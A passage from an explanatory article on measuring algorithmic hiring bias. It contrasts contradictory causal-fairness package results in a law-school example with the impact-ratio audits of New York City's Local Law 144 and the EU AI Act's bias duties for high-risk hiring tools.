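Its law school example shows why software results need checking. The predicted grades of white students are 0.98 higher than those of Black students, and direct and indirect effects account for almost all of this gap. Yet in the package's individual test, changing a student's race alters the prediction by only 0.001. The graph has no confounders, so the average individual change must equal the whole gap, which means at least one of the two results is wrong. Mahajan instead takes the difference to show that fairness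 can differ between individuals and groups.

### What audit rules ask for

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. For the firm in the zero-coefficient example, the ratio for women is 45.4/59.4 = 0.76. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no pass mark.

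This ratio can be computed without a causal graph, and two auditors with the same records will get the same value. But it can't show that the firm penalises men without degrees and favours men with degrees. The law does not require an estimate of the direct effect or any other causal quantity.

The European Union's AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk systems, although its duties for them do not apply until December 2027. Providers will then have to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify a measure of bias, so a provider could meet the duty with a causal decomposition, but the text does not require it to go beyond comparing rates.
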